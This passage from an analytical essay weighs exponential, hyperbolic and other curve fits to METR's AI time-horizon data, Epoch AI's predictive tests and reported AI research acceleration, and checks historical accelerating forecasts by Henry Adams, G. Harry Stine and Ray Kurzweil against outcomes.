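| Greenblatt | 2024 | about 185 days |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | about 135 days |
| Moss | models in the newer task set | about 131 days |
| *METR Time Horizons* | early 2026 | about 110 days |

Growth over the whole period has been faster than exponential, though it may have been exponential both before and after a speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* expects the fast pace to be temporary. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computing power, but they won't be able to once it is a large part.

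### A test that ran out of hard tasks

The estimates on METR's chart became much less precise as models approached the limits of its task set. In March 2026, METR wrote that the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

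The note also shows that the result for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the analysis. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR also tried counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. This improved the model's record, but its horizon fell to 9 hours because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

The human completion times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how this uncertainty affects the horizons. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single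 point on it. However, METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

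### Hyperbolas with dates from 2025 to 2027

Soon after GPT-5 came out, a forum post fitted METR's time horizons with the same hyperbola that others had used for population. The fitted curve reached its singularity on 6 November 2025 with an exponent k of 1, on 6 May 2026 with k = 2, and on 15 November 2026 with k = 3. The last date is two days after the doomsday date published in 1960. The post reported a much smaller error for these curves than for an exponential.

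A reader who checked the code found that the comparison was unfair. The post had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then measured both errors in hours. Fitting to logarithms makes the exponential less accurate on the longest horizons, where errors in hours are largest. When both curves were fitted the same way, the exponential fit better, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141 for the k = 2 hyperbola. (The reader's fuller write-up gave 0.209 for the hyperbola.) The post's author agreed and corrected it.

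The original post's results already weakly suggested that the exponential was better, because the error kept falling as k rose, all the way to k = 40. At that value the scale effect B is only 0.025, which is barely distinguishable from exponential growth. The author had ruled out large values of k by analogy with physics, where such exponents are usually close to 1.

We can compare these curves with Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026. For the table, we calculated each curve's prediction from the dates in the post, counting a month as 167 working hours.

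| Curve | Singularity | Predicted horizon, early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, k = 1 | 6 November 2025 | already infinite |
| Hyperbola, k = 2 | 6 May 2026 | 21 hours |
| Hyperbola, k = 3 | 15 November 2026 | 10 hours |
| Hyperbola, k = 4 | 29 May 2027 | 8 hours |
| Hyperbola, k = 5 | 11 December 2027 | 7 hours |
| Corrected exponential | none | 5.6 hours |
| METR's measurement | | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

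The exponential had fitted the earlier data better, but its prediction for six months later was less than half the measured value, and the k = 3 hyperbola came closest. This is weak support for a hyperbola, because the interval includes every curve's prediction except the first, and METR had changed its task set in the meantime. The singularity dates were less accurate. Three of the five have passed without the release of a model that could do tasks of any length. Opus 4.5, released later in the month of the first date, had a horizon of about five hours.

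### Four shapes that fit equally well

In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because it saw no slowdown and because small changes in the data would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling. Others have fitted S-curves, including in a February 2026 paper.

Moss reanalysed the individual task results, estimating the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. He then fitted four curves to ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. On his scale, the straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, and the quadratic means super-exponential growth. The power law can bend either way, but it bent upwards when fitted to the data. The saturating curve has a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well.

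| Path of ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

The dates are averages for when a model would complete half of such tasks. Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the singularity's estimated date hardly moved from the range he had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about it.

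In the discussion that followed, a METR researcher pointed out that Moss had left out models from before 2023, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. Moss added the older models and still found that the four curves fit about equally well, although all four were smooth and none captured a visible kink in the data.

METR's time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

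Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their own estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off there, steady gains in ability would make the horizon rise sharply, and the chart would look super-exponential.

### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

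A better way to choose between curves is to see which one best predicts the scores of later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with four measures: the logarithm of METR's horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

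Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. Three consisted of straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one break, and two separate lines for models with and without reasoning. (Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.) The other five could bend upwards. They were a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola,

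y = a + b/(t_c − t)

The horizon was expressed on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line represents exponential growth and the exponential curve represents double-exponential growth.

Epoch AI first fitted each curve to only the early models, at least four or five, and used it to predict all the later ones. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test until it reached the end of the data. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the next six months. The broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases.

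Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Its data also included only about a year of models from before the change, which makes a break hard to detect.

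This is the strongest evidence so far that AI progress accelerated, and it favours a one-time change of pace over continuous acceleration. It isn't decisive, because several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The three measures on which progress sped up also cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other areas may have accelerated less or not at all.

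In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the index's best score had been rising at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, which fits a straight line after a break. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend and five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, but one jump can't show whether the rate has changed again.

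Whether the index accelerates also depends on how its scale is defined. A time horizon is measured in hours, but the index has no external unit, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Stretching the top of the scale would turn a straight line into an upward curve without any change in the models.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A second change of pace may have begun inside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that outsiders rarely see. Its main finding, as reported in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), was that progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution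 to research probably explains most of the increase.

Cotra infers from the doubled pace of AI progress that researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra's estimate for today is higher, at about ten times, because the easiest improvements are used up sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

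Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her own arithmetic, the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. A single doubling of the rate is compatible with another break between two straight lines, and only a further increase would favour a curve. Outsiders also can't check much of the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

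### Why *AI 2027* assumed ever-shorter doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, included super-exponential growth in its forecast from the start. In one of its curves, each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. This curve is a hyperbola with B of about 0.15.

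One reason for the assumption was that doublings had already become faster in 2024. Another was that once a model can do long tasks, even longer ones may require few new skills. A model that can plan and correct its own work over a year may need little more to do so over two years, whereas going from one minute to two hours requires abilities that short tasks don't.

The main reason was how the horizon is defined. If an AI system were as good as skilled people at tasks of every length, there would be no length at which it started to fail more than half the time, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential is finite at every date, so anyone who expects AI to match people on all tasks by some date must expect the horizon to grow faster than any exponential before then.

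An infinite horizon doesn't require unlimited ability. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant hourly rate while working on a task. Its 50% horizon is 0.69 divided by that rate, so a rate of 0.1 per hour gives about 7 hours. The table shows how the horizon changes if the rate falls by 0.02 every year.

| Year | Fatal mistakes per hour | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 7 hours |
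| 1 | 0.08 | 9 hours |
| 2 | 0.06 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 0.04 | 17 hours |
| 4 | 0.02 | 35 hours |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

If a model's rate of fatal mistakes falls by the same amount each year and reaches zero in year 5, its horizon follows a hyperbola with a singularity in that year. The singularity means only that the model has stopped making fatal mistakes. If the rate halved every year instead, the horizon would double every year and stay finite. Ord's example of a machine's running time between mistakes works the same way.

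The argument is sound but incomplete in two ways. First, matching people may not give a model an infinite horizon. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, and many people who start a very long project fail. If most people fail at tasks that take a year, a model that only matches them will also fail at most of those tasks, so its horizon will be finite. Second, the argument doesn't show when or how the horizon would become infinite. The horizon could grow exponentially for many years and shoot up only at the end, or models could stop short of human reliability on long tasks.

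Critics also objected to the formula. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, the date of the singularity depends only on the length of the first doubling and on that percentage, so a horizon of one second reaches infinity in the same month as a horizon of one day. In Moss's fits, the starting level matters a great deal, because the horizon has to grow through every length in between at a speed estimated from the data.

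The curve's predictions soon proved too high. In August 2025 a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve predicted an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. METR's figure for the leading model at the end of the year, apparently Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes, about a sixth of the prediction. Even Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

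The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since replaced its forecast with a new model that expected coding to be fully automated later. Moss's 125-year threshold, the horizon at which an AI system could take over coding entirely, comes from that work. But the original scenario's claims about how much AI would speed up research have held up better, so the horizon curve and the scenario's overall pace have to be judged separately. Mowshowitz puts the doubling at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

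### Test tasks and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons are misleading whatever the shape of their growth curve, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He extended METR's chart with scores from the Epoch index and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, but data OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work imply 80% horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations required.

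The gap is smaller at 50% success but still large. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Months earlier, METR had estimated from its tests that the best models could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person more than 12 hours.

METR itself had warned of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and models did considerably worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

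Naam's 80% figures probably exaggerate the difference. If a fifth of the tasks that staff give an AI system are impossible or badly described, no system can reach 80% at any length, and its horizon will look very short however capable it is. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, though it covers only four months at one company. However, OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

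In its newest tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, the time horizon for tasks that a program can check could keep rising steeply, or even become infinite, while people still have to decide what is worth working on.

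## How have forecasts from accelerating curves turned out?

The 1960 population curve is the best-known accelerating forecast to have reached its date, but people had been making such forecasts for at least fifty years before it. Several others can also be checked now.

### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated 1 January 1909, the American historian Henry Adams argued that human thought passes through phases, as water turns from ice to liquid to steam, and that each phase is far shorter than the one before. The essay appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, a collection published after his death.

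Henry Adams started with a "Mechanical Phase" that began around 1600, with Galileo and Bacon, and ended in 1900. He assumed that the speed of thought is squared with each new phase, so each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. By this rule, the earlier Religious Phase had lasted 300², or 90,000 years, and the Electric Phase that followed the Mechanical would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

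The date of the limit depends almost entirely on when the Mechanical Phase ended. Adams calculated that if the phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025. He called the difference negligible because the last phase would still be about four years long, but the date moves by a century. He also suggested that the Mechanical Phase might have ended in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use. He gave no final date for that case, but his rule puts it in 1890, almost two decades before he wrote the essay.

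Adams's dates also depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. Counting in months moves the limit to about 1905, and counting in decades moves it to about 1978. The series also has no natural end. Adams's limit of thought falls in 1921 only because he stopped naming phases there. If we keep taking square roots, the phases after the Ethereal last about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years and approach one year each, so they never add up to a final date.

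Both 1921 and 2025 have passed without thought reaching any recognisable limit. Adams offered the scheme as a sketch for physicists to correct, and told them to try other values if it didn't match the facts. He was also vague about what the limit would look like, suggesting either an indefinitely long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces.

### Charts of top speed

Adams had no measurements of thought, but the top speed of travel can be measured. In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine describes a chart that the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research drew in 1953. It covered walking, horses, ships, trains, aeroplanes and rockets. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but the next one went faster, so the overall curve kept getting steeper. According to Stine, officers used the chart to predict that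 a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape the Earth's gravity shortly afterwards.

Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped Earth's gravity in January 1959. The forecast was impressive, though we know of it from an account written after it had come true. It also didn't extrapolate very far, since an American rocket had flown at about 5,000 miles an hour in 1949 and orbital speed, about 17,500, was less than four times that. The officers knew that engineers were working on such rockets, and they had drawn the chart to persuade the Air Force to take spaceflight seriously.

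Stine then extended the curve much further, to "near-infinite speeds by 1982" for vehicles with people on board, and worried that this might be too conservative. He admitted that he had no idea how anyone would travel so fast, but he concluded from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within twenty years. From other curves, he predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun gives off, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

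The Apollo astronauts reached almost 25,000 miles an hour in the late 1960s, and nobody has travelled much faster since. Platt looked at the same record of speeds only four years after Stine and judged that the acceleration was over, because he asked what faster travel would require and what it would be for. Stine held to his view and published a sequel, "Science Fiction Is Still Too Conservative!", in 1985, three years after the date in his forecast had passed.

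The introduction to Stine's essay also reports forecasts that experts made without a curve. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and predicted the first person in orbit between 1970 and 1980 and a trip to the Moon in the 1990s. The speed chart was much closer. When the magazine asked again in January 1960, the experts predicted a person in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969, and both predictions were right. By then the experts could follow actual rocket programmes, which gave them better information about the next decade than the curve did.

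### Kurzweil's forecasts for computing

Ray Kurzweil has made far more predictions with dates attached than Adams or Stine. Some extend a measured quantity, such as the computing power a dollar buys. Others concern what people will build with that power and how they will live.

The computing forecasts did well at first. Nordhaus's figures give a doubling time of 1.1 years for computing power per dollar between 1995 and 2006, and Kurzweil's 2001 curve gives 1.2. In the 1980s Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Chess players and programs have numerical ratings, so anyone could follow the computers' progress from year to year.

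Longer-range forecasts were too high. Kurzweil expected a leading supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second in 2009. In October 2010, he replied to a critic in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) that IBM would have such a machine in 2012, which he regarded as being off by only a few years. But the fastest computer at the time of his reply had about an eighth of that power. If power doubles every year, being three years late is the same error as being too high by a factor of eight.

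Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 computer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. One professional desktop computer of that period, which cost more than $10,000 in its fastest version, performed about 11 trillion, some 1,800 times fewer. Spending all the money on graphics cards would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Kurzweil's 2001 curve gives only about a ninth of the computing power he had predicted for 2019, so his prediction was too optimistic even by his own formula. The comparison with Epoch AI's data showed that the curve itself was more than 500 times too high by the end of 2025.

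### His predictions for 2009 and 2019

Most of the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* are about the uses of technology, which are harder to score. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Eighteen people signed up and nine returned ratings. Armstrong's separate account of the method explains that each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so that the early ones wouldn't get all the attention. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 on the same scale.

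| Predictions for | Assessed by | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% (partially correct) | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct" because they would come true within a year or two. He had earlier claimed 102 out of 108, so the number of predictions depends on how the text is divided.

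Much of the gap comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing music players worn on a sleeve and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboards, counting cameras and music players as computers. For his prediction that people would have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he noted that a processor with several cores could count as several computers.

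The volunteers' scores have problems too. The volunteers may not have known about recent products, and some of the true statements were easy to predict. One assessor pointed out that the prediction of intelligent roads for long-distance travel was false, but its companion, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, was true. The volunteers rated the continued existence of a human underclass as the most accurate prediction for 2019. A stricter test would mix real predictions with their opposites and have people score them without knowing the source. Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, since specific statements about the world ten years ahead would rarely come true by chance, but said he had "very poor self-assessment".

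Kurzweil replies that his critics expected these things to take decades or centuries, so his picture of the future is still the right one even if his dates were a few years early. This is a reasonable defense of the general picture, and some of the late predictions did come true. A commenter on Armstrong's results noted that live captions and translation apps, which Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, became practical only shortly before that year, while his predictions about hardware and biology did worse. But a forecast from an accelerating curve is mainly a claim about timing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil began studying rates of technological change because he saw businesses fail when their timing was wrong.

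The predictions for 2019 did worst when they needed more than faster computers. The volunteers who rated them unanimously judged five statements false, including predictions that a fully convincing virtual sense of touch would be widely available and that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. Such products need computing power, but engineers also have to build devices that work on the human body, and people have to want them. Stine's energy and lifespan curves failed in much the same way as his speed curve, because nothing in the data showed that the necessary inventions were possible.

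### Ageing, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has pushed back his forecasts about ageing as their dates approached. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to human lifespan every year. American life expectancy rose by about two years between 2001 and 2024. In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that from "roughly 2032" people would get back a full year for every year they live. Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that scientists are intrigued by the new date but far from convinced.

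Kurzweil has not changed his two main dates. Since 1999 he has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in conversation, by 2029. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He predicts the singularity, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold, for 2045. He still held to both dates in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always forecast to be twenty years away. The comparison fits the forecast about ageing better than these two, because their dates have stayed fixed.

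Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks good. Few people in 1999 expected AI to come so far so soon, and in a 2024 interview with Science Friday he said the forecast would probably come true before 2029. But success in 2029 would be weak evidence for his curve. One of the main reasons for the date was his projection of computing per dollar, which has turned out hundreds of times too high, and AI companies have made up for the shortfall partly by spending far more on chips.

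The 2045 forecast depends more directly on the computing curve. In The New York Times' *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*, Kurzweil held up a chart of computing power per dollar and said its rising line showed why the singularity was only 20 years away. If performance per dollar keeps growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured, $1,000 won't buy the computing power he projected for 2025 until about 2041.

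The shape of his curve has also changed. In 2010 he called the growth of computing "doubly exponential", but by 2024 he described it as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is an ordinary exponential. From the same starting point, an exponential takes longer than a double exponential to reach any given level, but he kept the date of 2045.

### Why the dates tend to be close

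The table lists some of the dates at which curves or series in this literature run out, including one that its author rejected.

| Year of work | Author and subject | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Adams, phases of thought | 1921 | 12 |
| 1960 | Von Foerster and colleagues, world population | 2026 | 66 |
| 1961 | Stine, top speed | 1982 | 21 |
| 1998 | Hanson, world output (the rejected hyperbola) | 2004 | 6 |
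| 2001 | Johansen and Sornette, population and stock prices | 2052 | 51 |
| 2018 | Korotayev, Modis's milestones | 2029 | 11 |
| 2020 | Roodman, world output | 2047 | 27 |

Some of these records go back millions or billions of years, but none of the dates is more than 70 years ahead. For hyperbolas, much of this follows from the mathematics. A fitted singularity can't fall before the last observation, because the curve would have become infinite while the real quantity was still finite. How far ahead it falls depends mostly on recent growth. With B = 1, a quantity growing at 2% a year would reach its singularity in 50 years and one growing at 5% in 20, whether the record covers a century or a million years.

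Forecasters are also more likely to fit an accelerating curve when growth has recently been fast, which brings the date closer.

A close date is probably also more likely to become famous. The data often allow a range of dates, and one that readers may live to see makes better news than one in 2300. A close date is more useful for persuasion too. Von Foerster used doomsday to draw attention to birth control, much as the Air Force officers used their speed chart to promote spaceflight. And a date is easier to remember than a growth rate.

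Some people suspect that forecasters have a more personal motive. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict exciting technologies for the last years of their lives. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who looked at people's public predictions that we would be able to copy our minds into computers. She reportedly found that each person expected this around the time they would turn seventy. But the story comes from Kelly, who heard it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

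Larger collections of predictions about human-level AI don't support the law. If it held, older people should expect AI sooner, but AI Impacts reports a correlation of only −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a second test, which compared each prediction with the forecaster's remaining life expectancy. Most predictions missed the expected end of the forecaster's life by decades, with at most a weak effect among people of about fifty. Armstrong did find that more than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, so forecasters favour the near future, but apparently at a similar distance whatever their age.

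These predictions were about AI in general, and few came from fitted curves. AI Impacts adds that the law might still apply to technologies that could save the forecaster's own life, such as copying minds. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, beyond an ordinary lifespan. He would be about 84 in 2032, when he expects medicine to start giving back a year for every year lived. That date fits the law, but his earlier date for this was 2011, when he was 63 and well short of an ordinary lifespan. One forecaster's dates aren't enough to establish whether hope influenced them.
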